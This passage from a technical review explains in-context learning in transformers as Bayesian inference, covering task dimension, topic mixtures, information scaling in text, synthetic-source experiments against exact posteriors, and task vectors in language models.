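A finite set of tasks also limits the information. A million equally likely tasks can supply at most 20 bits. But a very large set, such as the 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of the thousand home cities, can have a limit that no realistic context reaches. Counting coordinates means little without something like the regularity condition, because we could write the whole list as the digits of a single number and call θ one-dimensional. The regularity condition rules this out, since a tiny change in θ can greatly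 change the forecast for the last person's city.

A function with unlimited detail has no fixed dimension. If we measure a curve of limited steepness, with noise, at n random points between 0 and 1, we can split the interval into m bins and estimate one height for each. The curve varies by about 1/m within a bin, and the noise in the average of the bin's n/m points is about √(m/n). Adding bins helps until these two errors are equal, at m = n^(1/3), so the best number of heights is about 10 for a thousand points and about 100 for a million. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* describes the general pattern, in which the description becomes more detailed as data accumulate and the information grows as a power of n instead of a logarithm. The Gaussian processes of Müller and colleagues also have no fixed dimension, even though a transformer predicted them very well.

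Few tasks, few dimensions and a short summary often go together, but they are separate properties. Zhang and colleagues drew points at random from one of 784 rectangles on a grid. Despite the number of tasks, five numbers give the exact posterior: the four edges of the smallest box around the points, and how many points there are. (Their probe, which had to recover all 784 probabilities, picked out the right rectangle 87% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50, when the grid was evenly spaced.)

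A one-dimensional task variable doesn't guarantee a short exact summary of the data. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, and the posterior for its centre depends on every observation separately. The information that n observations give about the centre still grows only as ½ log₂ n, so a short approximate summary does nearly as well.

Even when there are only two possible tasks, a short summary of the context may not be enough for prediction. Suppose a source writes a random text and then repeats it, either forwards or backwards. There is at most one bit to learn about θ, but predicting the repetition requires the whole text, because the prediction still depends on the context once θ is known. The passage about Ann is similar. A model needs very little information to recognise the task as "answer the question from the text", but it still has to get the city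 from the passage.

### Topics as a task variable for text

The best-known candidate for a fixed-dimensional variable in ordinary text is a document's mix of topics. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard model, a topic is a list of word probabilities. A geology topic, for example, makes "mineral" likely. Each document has its own mixture of, say, 20 topics, and the model draws every word from this mixture without regard to order. The task variable is 20 proportions that sum to 1, however long the document is, and the word counts contain all the information the document gives about them.

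In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models represent this mixture. They fitted LDA with 20 topics to a collection of newsgroup posts and to Wikipedia articles, then trained linear probes to predict LDA's mixture for each document from a language model's activations. They measured how often the probe and LDA agreed on the main topic. GPT-2, with 124 million weights, reached 61% on the posts and 87% on Wikipedia. Llama 2, with 7 billion, did about as well, at 63% and 87%. A GPT-2 with random weights reached 27% and 58%, and guessing would give 5%.

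So training does add topic information to the activations beyond what the words alone reveal. But the words reveal a lot, as the 58% for an untrained network suggests. On artificial documents with known topics, vectors for single words, trained directly to predict the mixture, did better than the transformer (79 to 86% against 71 to 83%, depending on how evenly the documents mixed their topics). When transformers trained on one set of artificial topics were probed for another, accuracy was much lower, which makes it less likely that the earlier accuracy came entirely from the probes' own training.

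Probing can show that a model has inferred the topic, but not that the topic is all it needs from the context. Measurements of the loss suggest that it needs far more. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four models falls as the context gets longer. On web pages it was still falling at around 10,000 characters. They consider whether this could happen because the model keeps learning a variable shared by the whole text, such as a topic mixture, more precisely. The loss should then level off at the randomness that remains once the variable is known. It didn't level off, so that randomness would have to be below half a bit per character. For words of five letters and a space, this is under 3 bits per word, equivalent to choosing among fewer than eight equally likely words. Drawing words independently from a topic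 leaves far more uncertainty than that.

Poems were an exception, with a higher loss that did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues caution that differences between genres could reflect the models' training data as well as the texts themselves.

### Does the useful information in text level off?

Whatever θ is, its dimension affects how much the earlier part of a text reveals about the later part, measured as the mutual information between two adjacent stretches of n tokens. If θ is a regular d-dimensional variable and the observations are independent given θ, each doubling of n adds about d/2 bits. For a source with finitely many hidden states and known parameters, the mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas et al., 2025) gives an extreme example in which one randomly chosen token is repeated throughout the text. Tokens any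 distance apart are then perfectly correlated, but two long stretches share no more information than two single tokens do.

Llama 3.1 405B predicted the second half of passages of real text with and without the first half in its context. The reduction in total log loss from including the first half estimates the mutual information between the two halves. A second estimate also used second halves paired with first halves from other passages. On Wikipedia and on books from before 1919, both estimates grew as a power of the passage length, over thousands of tokens.

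Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, put the exponents from that work at roughly 0.57 to 0.76. Every doubling of the length would multiply the information by 1.5 to 1.7, whereas a fixed-dimensional variable would only add a constant. Their own method measures how much the loss at a fixed place in a document falls when the preceding context doubles. If θ has a fixed dimension, the extra loss is proportional to 1/n, so the benefit of doubling halves each time. With the exponents above, it shrinks only to 74–85% of its previous size. Using four models from two families, they found that the benefit followed a power law, with the same form at every length they measured. They note that a reduction in a model's loss is a proxy for mutual information and isn't guaranteed to equal or bound it.

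At much shorter range, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, found that the next-token loss fell as n^−0.325 on simple children's stories and n^−0.265 on Wikipedia, so halving it takes a context about 8 or 14 times as long, respectively. These exponents are not directly comparable with 1/n, because they fitted the whole loss and not just the part that context can remove. If some loss would remain however long the context, the removable part falls faster than these exponents indicate. Their results also cover only a few tens of tokens, where completing phrases and sentences probably matters more than working out what a document is about.

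This kind of growth may occur because texts keep stating new facts. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) illustrates this with a source called the Santa Fe process. Each statement consists of a fact's number k and its value, a single bit that never changes. The source draws the numbers independently, with a probability that falls roughly as k^−α for some α above 1. Common facts soon repeat, but rare ones keep appearing for the first time, and the information grows as n^(1/α). The order of the statements doesn't affect their probability, so a source can be exchangeable without having a fixed-dimensional task variable.

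Dębowski cites an exponent of about 0.8, which was estimated by compressing large collections of text and is similar across languages and scripts. If natural text were a Santa Fe process with this exponent, a text ten times as long would state about 6.3 times as many different facts. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (2022) uses such estimates to derive only an upper limit on the number of independent facts, so real texts may contain fewer.

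*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers another explanation for the slow fall in loss that Scheibner and colleagues measured, attributing it to a forecaster's remaining uncertainty about the hidden grammar behind the text. It assumes that a forecaster who knew the grammar would gain little from more context. This is Bayesian inference about a task variable, but a grammar has far more coordinates than a topic mixture, so power-law growth is compatible with a Bayesian account. Such growth counts against a *small* fixed-dimensional variable, but it doesn't show whether the rest is grammar, facts or something else.

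These measurements also cannot rule out a fixed but enormous dimension. If the task variable had a million coordinates, a few thousand tokens would be too few to reach the stage of logarithmic growth. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so it remains open whether the observed scaling would continue in longer texts. The distinction between an enormous fixed dimension and no fixed dimension hardly matters for a model with a context of a few thousand tokens, since the useful summary keeps growing either way.

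A text with no small task variable can still contain passages that have one. A few lines settle the format and language pair of the translation prompt, whatever the surrounding document is like. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes a law that models performance on three tasks as levelling off as the prompt gets longer, at a characteristic length that differs between tasks. We would expect this if the early part of a prompt made the task clear and the rest added little, so the law gives some support to the idea that these tasks have few dimensions. It doesn't establish this, because performance can level off for other reasons, such as a model's limited ability.

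## How closely small trained transformers match the exact posterior

When an experimenter chooses the training tasks, Bayes' rule gives the correct forecast at every position of a test sequence, and we can compare the network's forecast with it. Much of the early work used regression. According to Feder and Urbanke, it found that sufficiently large transformers followed the Bayesian forecast, both on single families of functions and on mixtures of families, but departed from it on functions outside the training families. More recent experiments also cover sequences of symbols and measure the difference between the two forecasts in fractions of a bit.

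### Codes, hidden states and regression

Agarwal and colleagues designed "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are tasks with a computable posterior and far too many variants for a network to memorise.

One task is the secret code from the previous section, which gives each of 20 symbols a different replacement (a bijection). Each sequence uses a new code. After k pairs, a symbol that hasn't appeared yet is equally likely to have any of the 20 − k unused replacements, so the exact forecast has an entropy of log₂(20 − k) bits. This falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 1 bit after 18 pairs. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million weights was trained for 150,000 steps of 64 sequences each, so it saw at most 9.6 million of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. On 2,000 new codes, the entropy of its forecasts differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average.

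The Markov task is a larger version of the example with two coins that someone keeps swapping. A hidden state moves at random among five possibilities, and each state produces one of five symbols with its own probabilities. All these probabilities change from sequence to sequence, but each sequence has a header that lists them, so the network only has to infer the current state. The exact method keeps a probability for each of the five states and updates them after every symbol. At the training length of 20 symbols, the transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 symbols and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50.

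The network was trained on sequences of up to 20 symbols, and its error grew gradually beyond that length. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned a general updating rule, because a method that worked only for the trained positions should have failed abruptly after the twentieth symbol. They also trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error was still only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, but it rose to 0.56 bits at 30 and 1.79 bits at 50. A network can therefore match the posterior closely at the training length while using a method that soon fails on longer sequences.

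In the regression task, the network receives six noisy examples of a linear function with three weights and predicts a distribution over 41 bins for the output at a new input. The average KL divergence between its forecast and the exact one was 0.034 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A bell curve of the right width has this divergence if its centre is off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The match is looser than on the other tasks, but closer than that of a feedforward network of similar size with neither attention nor a running memory, which had a divergence of 0.22 nats.

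All of these networks predict the next output, but a transformer can also learn to produce the posterior itself. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to draw samples from the posterior over a statistical model's hidden quantities. The samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard but slow method.

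### Entropy and the full distribution

The main results for the codes and the Markov task compare entropies, which can match even when the forecasts differ, as in the earlier coin example with heads and tails reversed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also report KL divergences. For the codes, the average was 0.00082 nats for symbols new to the sequence and below 0.000001 nats for symbols that had already appeared, where the network only has to repeat the earlier replacement. For the Markov task, the divergence was 0.00011 nats. If these figures are right, the networks matched the whole distribution and not just its entropy.

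However, some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. A comparison of several architectures gives the transformer larger errors:

| Network | Entropy error, codes (bits) | Entropy error, Markov task (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The transformer's error on the Markov task is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported elsewhere. The paper attributes this to a smaller network, matched in size to the others, but the two sizes it gives, 2.7 and 2.68 million weights, are practically the same. The design it describes for the Markov task, with nine layers and vectors of 256 numbers, would need about 7.1 million weights. The paper also says that symbols never repeat in the code task, yet it reports results for repeated symbols.

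The divergence for the Markov task has a problem of its own. The paper gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, as 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence in nats must be at least twice the square of this distance, or 0.00065. The reported value is 0.00011, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. (Some writers define the distance without the half, but the minimum would then still be 0.00016.)

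An entropy error of 0.000075 bits is also hard to reconcile with that divergence. If an event has probability 0.707 and the forecast is 0.70, the divergence is about 0.0001 nats, but the entropy is off by almost 0.009 bits, over a hundred times the reported error. Opposite errors within a forecast can cancel, but they would have to cancel almost perfectly at nearly every position.

It seems safest to conclude that the transformer's error on the Markov task at the training length was at most about a twentieth of a bit, far lower than the feedforward network's. Attention isn't necessary for this kind of updating, since Mamba did better than the transformer on the Markov task, though it was slower to learn associative recall. Mamba reads symbols in order and uses their content to select what to keep in a fixed-size memory. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, succeeded on the codes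 but not on the Markov task.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined the code network's layers and attention heads. Removing any single layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. Attention was diffuse in the first layer, and in the last it was concentrated on the symbols that were still possible. They interpret these results as the network eliminating hypotheses layer by layer. The attention patterns support that interpretation better than the removals do, because removing a layer could also cause large errors in a network that worked some other way.

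### Sources whose contexts share structure

In the Markov task, the header gives the network everything except the current state. Feder and Urbanke made the network infer much more from the sequence. Most of their sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the current one. With 64 symbols, each current symbol has its own row of 64 probabilities, and the 64 rows are far too many to learn separately from a sequence of about a thousand symbols. But the rows are related, and a forecaster that knows how can use what follows one symbol to predict what follows another.

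The relation differs between sources:

- **Known pairs:** each of the 64 symbols stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, which change independently. Two tables of 8 × 8 probabilities therefore replace one of 64 × 64.
- **Hidden pairs:** this is the 16-symbol source described earlier, where the assignment of symbols to pairs is new in every sequence.
- **Shared base:** every row is a differently distorted version of one unknown list of symbol frequencies.
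- **Uniform base:** the rows have no such list in common, which makes this source a control.
- **Mixture:** the sequence comes from the known-pairs, shared-base or uniform-base family, and the network has to work out which.

The reference is a Bayesian forecaster that is given the family and the prior, but not the parameters of the particular sequence. The table gives the largest gap, in bits per token, between the transformer and the reference at any tested length. Where an entry has two figures, they come from two training runs.

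| Source | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Known pairs | 2 layers: 0.124 | 4 layers: 0.044, 0.049 |
| Hidden pairs | 2 layers: 0.13, 0.13 | 8 layers: 0.025, 0.022 |
| Shared base (8 layers: first 64 tokens) | 2 layers: 0.217, 0.220 | 8 layers: 0.007, 0.005 |
| Uniform base | 2 layers: 0.087 | 4 layers: 0.037, 0.041 |
| Mixture (first 4 tokens) | 2 layers: 0.020, 0.019 | 4 layers: 0.008, 0.007 |

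The gaps were often much smaller by the end of the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the four-layer networks were within 0.006 bits of the reference on known pairs. Two layers were enough for a fairly close match when the tokens made the structure visible, but not when the network had to discover the pairs or the base frequencies.

For hidden pairs, increasing network size reduced the gap more than adding training data did. Four times as many training sequences reduced the two-layer gap after 1,024 tokens from 0.105 to 0.091 bits in one run and from 0.096 to 0.082 in the other. Four-layer networks with the original amount of training had gaps of 0.071 and 0.037 bits, though these two runs differ considerably. The four-layer networks also used longer vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

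Feder and Urbanke suggest that depth matters because a layer can only use what earlier layers have computed, and handling hidden pairs takes three steps that must happen in order. The network must count what follows each symbol, compare these counts to find out which symbols belong together, and then make its forecast. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not examine the networks' activations.

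Uncertainty about the pairs raises the loss of even the ideal Bayesian forecaster. There are about 259 million distinct ways to arrange the 16 symbols, so identifying the right one takes up to 28 bits. The Bayesian forecaster's total loss over 1,024 predictions was 27.5 bits higher than that of a forecaster that knew the arrangement. The two-layer transformers' loss was 105 to 108 bits higher than the Bayesian forecaster's, while the eight-layer transformers' loss was only 8 to 10 bits higher.

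The networks also benefited from a narrower prior about as much as Bayesian forecasters did. One transformer was trained on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. When both were tested on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first had a total log loss 2.293 bits lower over 256 predictions. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian forecasters was 2.290 bits.

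### Changing the source after training

Matching a learning curve is fairly weak evidence, because many methods improve with more data. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how the Bayesian forecaster would respond to unusual conditions and tested whether the transformers, with their weights fixed, responded the same way.

The test with shuffled symbols described earlier used the known-pairs source. A forecaster that still reads each symbol by its old meaning sees two numbers, U and V, that no longer change independently. It has no means of representing the connection between them, so part of its extra loss remains however long the sequence is. If U′ and V′ are the next two numbers and H stands for entropy, the part that remains is

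H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

The first two terms are the uncertainty left when each number is predicted from its own past, and the last is the uncertainty left when the pair is predicted from the past of both numbers. For sources with strongly uneven probabilities, the formula gives a limit of 2.237 bits per token. The extra losses given earlier, 2.30 bits for the Bayesian forecaster and 2.31 for the two-layer transformer, are slightly higher because they come from a finite sequence of 1,024 tokens. For sources with less uneven probabilities, the limit was 0.966 bits, and the losses were 1.039 for the forecaster and 1.040 for the transformer.

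The match was worse earlier in the sequence. After 32 tokens, the two-layer transformer's loss was 0.21 bits higher than the Bayesian forecaster's on the strongly uneven sources and 0.32 bits higher on the less uneven ones. With four layers, the differences were about 0.06 and 0.09 bits.

Another test replaced one or both of the 8 × 8 tables after 256 tokens, without signalling the change. The Bayesian forecaster assumes that the tables never change, so observations from the old tables continue to distort its predictions. With both tables replaced, its extra loss at token 1,024 was 0.417 bits, compared with 0.062 without a change. The transformer's extra losses were 0.416 and 0.066 bits, so it adapted just as slowly.

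The theory also predicts that two new tables should add twice as many bits as one. The Bayesian forecast for a pair is the product of separate forecasts for its two numbers, so their KL divergences add. For the transformer, one new table added 0.173 bits and two added 0.350, close to the predicted 0.345. Any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and in the same way would pass this test, so the nearly equal losses are better evidence of Bayesian behaviour than the doubling.

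When a symbol appears for the first time, the sequence contains no direct evidence about what follows it. A uniform guess among 64 symbols has a log loss of 6 bits. With a shared base, the Bayesian forecaster can still use the other rows, and in one setting this reduced the loss by 0.799 bits after 64 tokens. An eight-layer transformer reduced it by 0.793 bits. With a uniform base, the other rows don't help, and the transformer's loss stayed within about 0.0005 bits of the uniform guess, so each network had learned whether the other rows were useful for its source.

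Counting symbols doesn't explain this success. On the most uneven shared-base sources, a forecaster that used only symbol counts lost 0.21 bits more than the Bayesian one after 64 tokens. The transformer's excess was 0.01, which is within the margin of error. (A further test measured when copying an earlier continuation starts to pay.)

The agreement was weaker when the transformer trained on coin biases of 0.2 and 0.8 was tested on other kinds of sequences. On coins with a bias of 0.4, its extra loss after 256 flips was 0.130 bits per flip, compared with 0.151 for exact Bayesian inference. When the bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips, the transformer's loss was at one point 0.17 bits below the Bayesian one. The transformer trained on all biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian reference in these tests.

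This fits the earlier point that training hardly constrains forecasts for very rare counts. Nearly equal numbers of heads and tails, for example, are very rare when the bias must be 0.2 or 0.8 but common when any bias is possible. The transformer did reproduce the Bayesian error on shuffled symbols, which also come from outside the training distribution, possibly because the counts for each number, taken separately, still looked like counts from training.

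### Mixtures of task types

Wakayama and Suzuki separate errors of this kind from unavoidable uncertainty. A predictor's expected squared error is the sum of the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the predictor's output and the ideal prediction, and the posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the examples.

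In the two-coin example, after heads, heads, tails, the posterior gives probability 0.8 to the coin with bias 0.8 and 0.2 to the coin with bias 0.2, so the ideal forecast of the bias is 0.68. Its expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.0576, which is the posterior variance. A network that forecasts 0.70 has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.058. The difference of 0.0004 is the Bayes gap, and it equals the squared difference between the two forecasts, 0.02². Better training can reduce this gap but not the posterior variance, which falls on average with more flips.

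The split holds for any architecture, but the stronger results need further assumptions. They require a finite number of task types, such as linear and curved functions, and examples that are independent once the function is fixed. The exponential fall in error described earlier also requires each new example to provide, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence against every wrong type. Two nearly indistinguishable types would take many examples to separate. The bound on the Bayes gap for the simplified equal-attention network requires the ideal prediction to change smoothly with the examples. That network can average across examples but can't use attention to retrieve a particular one.

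The experiments used a more realistic transformer, modelled on GPT-2, and a mixture of linear and non-linear functions with a computable posterior. The transformer's error closely followed that of the ideal predictor. After about three examples, it was also close to the error of a predictor given the function type from the start. The measured Bayes gap depended jointly on the number of training prompts and their length. A formula using both explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas using only one explained 2 to 3%. These results support the trends in the theory but do not establish its exact rates.

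### When many tasks remain plausible

The result was less favourable on MetaHMM, a test described in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*. It uses 12,288 hidden Markov models built from shared components, each with 20 hidden states and 50 symbols. The network receives no header, so it has to infer from the sequence both which model is in use and its current state. Computing the exact forecast requires running every model's belief update and averaging their predictions, weighted by the posterior probability of each model.

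Four transformers with 1.1 to 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of 200 symbols, all matched the exact forecast at the start of a sequence, drifted away from it over the next symbols, and then approached it again as the sequence went on. The temporary rise in divergence was smaller for larger networks but never disappeared. Training on sequences of random length, which gave more weight to short contexts, brought no significant improvement.

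The paper suggests that a network can memorise suitable forecasts for the first few symbols, before the number of possible sequences grows too large. Prediction is then harder, because many models remain plausible and the network has to average over them within a fixed amount of computation. It becomes easier again once the evidence points to one model. A task variable with few possible values can still require a lot of computation. Identifying one of the 12,288 models takes only 13.6 bits, but the straightforward exact method tracks 20 beliefs for each model, or about 246,000 numbers in all.

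The tests used 1,000 models that were absent from training, so an ideal predictor for the training data would have given them zero probability. This probably doesn't explain the rise, because leaving out 8% of the models hardly changes a forecast averaged over thousands of them. The omission could matter more on long sequences, where the evidence favours a single model.

The result is compatible with the close match on Agarwal and colleagues' Markov task, where the header removes the uncertainty about the model. It also resembles a pattern in Feder and Urbanke's results, where several gaps were largest at intermediate lengths: after 32 tokens for known pairs, 128 for a uniform base and 256 for hidden pairs. The eight-layer networks came within 0.025 bits of the exact forecast for hidden pairs despite the 259 million possible arrangements, so the number of tasks alone doesn't determine how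 difficult the averaging is.

One proposed remedy is to separate inference from prediction. A second network produces several guesses of the task from the context, the transformer makes a forecast for each guess, and the system averages the forecasts. This improved the smallest MetaHMM transformer, and more guesses helped more. But for the largest transformer, the combined system did worse than the transformer alone.

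### From synthetic sources to language models

In these experiments, transformers with at most about 26 million weights learned nearly exact Bayesian forecasts for several kinds of synthetic source, after training on up to tens of millions of sequences. How closely they match the exact forecasts can depend on network size, context length and whether the test resembles the training data. Agarwal and colleagues call their results a lower bound for reasoning in language models, because a model that failed on such simple tasks could hardly succeed on language. The results show that transformers can do this inference, but a language model might still not use it on text.

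As with the coin-flip forecasts of language models, this is hard to check directly because nobody knows the prior behind the training text. A suitable prior may not even exist. Feder and Urbanke note that if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, there is no Bayesian forecaster of the kind they describe for the model to imitate.

They still use their tests to make some predictions about language models. On text unlike its training data, a model should keep incurring extra loss however long the prompt is. When the source changes, it should adapt as slowly as a forecaster that assumes the source is fixed. Gupta and colleagues' finding that models discount older flips already casts doubt on the second prediction. Real text often changes subject or speaker, so training on it favors predictions that allow for change, unlike training only on fixed sources.

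## Few-shot prompts and task vectors in language models

Even without an exact posterior to compare with, the Bayesian account predicts roughly how a few-shot prompt should work in a language model. The translation prompt from the first section runs from "dog: chien" to "window:". Suppose a model starts by giving the task "translate into French" a probability of 1%. Suppose also that this task gives each correct French word a probability of 0.8, while the alternatives give it 0.04. Each pair then multiplies the odds in favour of French by 20. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.)

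| Pairs seen | Probability of the French task | Log loss on the next French word (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 0.802 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.32 |

All the pairs are equally strong evidence, but the later ones reduce the loss less. The second pair lowers the loss on the next word by almost 2 bits and the fourth by less than 0.02 bits, because by then there is hardly any doubt left about the task. The loss levels off at 0.32 bits, the same as for a forecaster who knew the task.

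### Examples with wrong labels

A Bayesian learner can recognise a task even from examples with wrong answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in few-shot prompts with random picks from the possible answers. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, which covers 12 models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on 26 datasets, accuracy fell only slightly and stayed well above the accuracy without examples. It fell further, by up to 16 percentage points, when they replaced the inputs with unrelated text or the answers with unrelated English words.

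Suppose a prompt lists film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative" at random. A wrong label might have a probability of 0.1 if the task is to judge sentiment, but both words have a probability near zero if the task is to name the subject of a text. Even a wrong label is therefore evidence for the sentiment task over the subject task.

However, wrong labels also support the hypothesis that the labels are random. One right and one wrong label together have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the sentiment task and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under random labelling. After sixteen examples, half of them wrong, the odds have shifted towards random labelling by a factor of about 3,500. A Bayesian learner would keep judging sentiment only if its prior made random labelling thousands of times less likely than the sentiment task. Random labelling may be that rare in web text, but enough wrong labels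 should still change the forecast.

Labels matter more when the model can't have learned the answers in training. The Stanford post cites an experiment by Rong in which GPT-3 almost perfectly learned an invented classification, such as labelling sports as animals and vegetables as sports. It must have learned that mapping from the examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that large models can also follow systematically swapped labels, while small ones mostly ignore the swap. With the probabilities above, each swapped label favours the swapped task by nine to one, so a Bayesian learner should adapt quickly unless its prior probability of swapping is close to zero.

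A model did better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in its training text, which the post also counts as support for the Bayesian account. This evidence is weaker, because a model that had memorised more of the common sums would show the same pattern.

### Task vectors

If a few examples are enough to identify the task, the model could store the result in its activations and apply it to any new input. Researchers call this stored result a task vector or function vector. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) defines it as an activation that transfers the task when copied into another prompt. For example, suppose we copy an activation from the translation prompt into a list of antonyms that ends with "hot:". If the model then answers "chaud" instead of "cold", the activation carried the translation task.

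According to Raj and Reddy, studies have consistently found task vectors in the middle layers of language models from different families. Certain attention heads build these vectors from the examples in the prompt. A task vector has the same size regardless of the number of examples, so it is the kind of summary that a fixed-dimensional task variable makes possible.

Raj and Reddy also ask why a network would build the vector over several layers. In their simplified transformers, each layer takes a few measurements of the task by averaging over the examples, and what it measures can depend on earlier results. For linear regression with a bell-curve prior, one layer that takes all the measurements at once does just as well as several layers, because the uncertainty left by a measurement doesn't depend on its result.

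Depth helps when the possible tasks form a tree. A tree with ten levels of branching has 1,023 branching points, but a network needs only ten measurements if it uses each result to choose which point to measure next. Trained networks matched the theory's quantitative predictions, and swapping intermediate results between contexts changed what information later layers collected. A language model might similarly recognise that the task is translation before it identifies the language, but these experiments used only artificial regression tasks.

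### The posterior as a mixture of task vectors

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested whether task vectors represent the posterior in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased six-sided dice, on Markov chains with six symbols, and on noisy linear regression with six weights. In the basic version, each kind of data had three possible tasks, for example three dice. The vector v for a task is the average activation late in sequences from that task, minus the average over all tasks.

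They define four properties that the activations at a given layer may have:

1. As the context grows, the activation comes to depend only on the task and the current token.
2. The two contributions add up. The activation approaches m + v + u, where m is the mean activation at that position, v the vector for the task and u a vector for the current token.
3. While the task is still uncertain, a weighted average of the task vectors takes the place of v. The weights are never negative and sum to 1.
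4. Each weight is approximately the posterior probability of its task.

If the fourth property holds for the coins with biases 0.8 and 0.2, the activation after heads, heads, tails is close to m + 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₂ + u. The fourth property implies the third, and it also implies the others once the task is clear from the context.

At the end of a sequence, the task and the current token together explained at least 91.6% of the variation in the activations at every layer reported. Their contributions were roughly additive in most layers, but in the last layers for Markov chains, about half of the explained variation came from interactions between task and token. A further analysis traced these interactions to the model's preparation of its output. The claims about task vectors therefore apply to the middle layers.

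The weights followed the exact posterior closely. In one middle layer of the Markov network, they accounted for 98% of the variation in the posterior and always gave the largest weight to the most probable task. Random vectors of the same length accounted for 16%. This control is useful because the third property was a weak test by itself. The random vectors still explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 90% for the real vectors.

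To test whether the network uses these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones and compared the output with the correct forecast for the new mixture. The average KL divergence fell from 0.11 without the replacement to 0.03 with it for dice, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1, which is still large for outputs with a typical size of about 2.5.

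Controls on the Markov network show that the individual vectors matter. Swapping two of them gave a divergence of 0.14, and assigning all three to the wrong tasks gave 0.20. Forecasting from only the most heavily weighted task would give 0.09, so the network was blending tasks rather than choosing one. This is much stronger evidence for a posterior inside the network than matching outputs or a successful probe. However, it covers only three tasks, and a posterior over three tasks can be described with two numbers.

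### Learning a task that was absent from training

A posterior over three known dice helps little with a fourth, so Yan and colleagues added rarer tasks. The three main tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and between 1 and 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%. They compared the network with two ideal forecasters, one whose prior covers only the training tasks and one whose prior covers every task of that kind. For dice, the second forecaster gives a face the probability (1 + times seen)/(6 + number of rolls), which is analogous to the earlier formula for a coin with any bias.

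When there were few minor tasks, the network's forecasts were closer to those of the forecaster with the list. When there were many, they were closer to those of the forecaster that allows for every task, and the network also did well on new tasks. Yan and colleagues call this second way of predicting "extrapolative task learning".

More tasks also mean less data for each one. With 1,024 minor tasks, each supplied only about 375 of the 3.8 million training sequences. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per minor task constant in the Markov experiment, the network continued to behave as if it had memorised the list, up to 256 tasks, the most they could test this way. Wider networks changed over at a higher number of minor tasks, about 390 for the widest and 32 for the narrowest. Task diversity thus seems to cause the change mainly by leaving too little data to memorise each task.

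Raventós and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a diversity threshold in linear regression. In the title of their paper, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they call the more general behaviour non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the finite list of training tasks. But Yan and colleagues show that it is exact Bayesian inference under a wider prior. The experimenters drew the training tasks from this prior, so it wasn't chosen afterwards to fit the forecasts, which would have made the defence empty.

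The two ways of predicting also depend on different parts of the activations. Three task vectors that sum to zero span a plane, whose two dimensions are too few to represent every six-sided die accurately, since a die's probabilities can vary in five. In networks trained on many tasks, the activations for new tasks moved away from this plane.

Yan and colleagues then suppressed either the plane or a separate set of directions that they had chosen for its effect on minor tasks. The table gives the increase in loss as a percentage of all the improvement that context normally brings:

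| Data | Suppressed | Main tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Other directions | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Other directions | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Other directions | 3% | 85% |

Values can exceed 100% because the intervention subtracts more than the whole component. Suppressing random directions worsened the result by about 3% or less. In the last layer of the dice network, the other directions mostly encoded how often each face had come up, the summary the wider prior requires.

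### Word tasks and personas in language models

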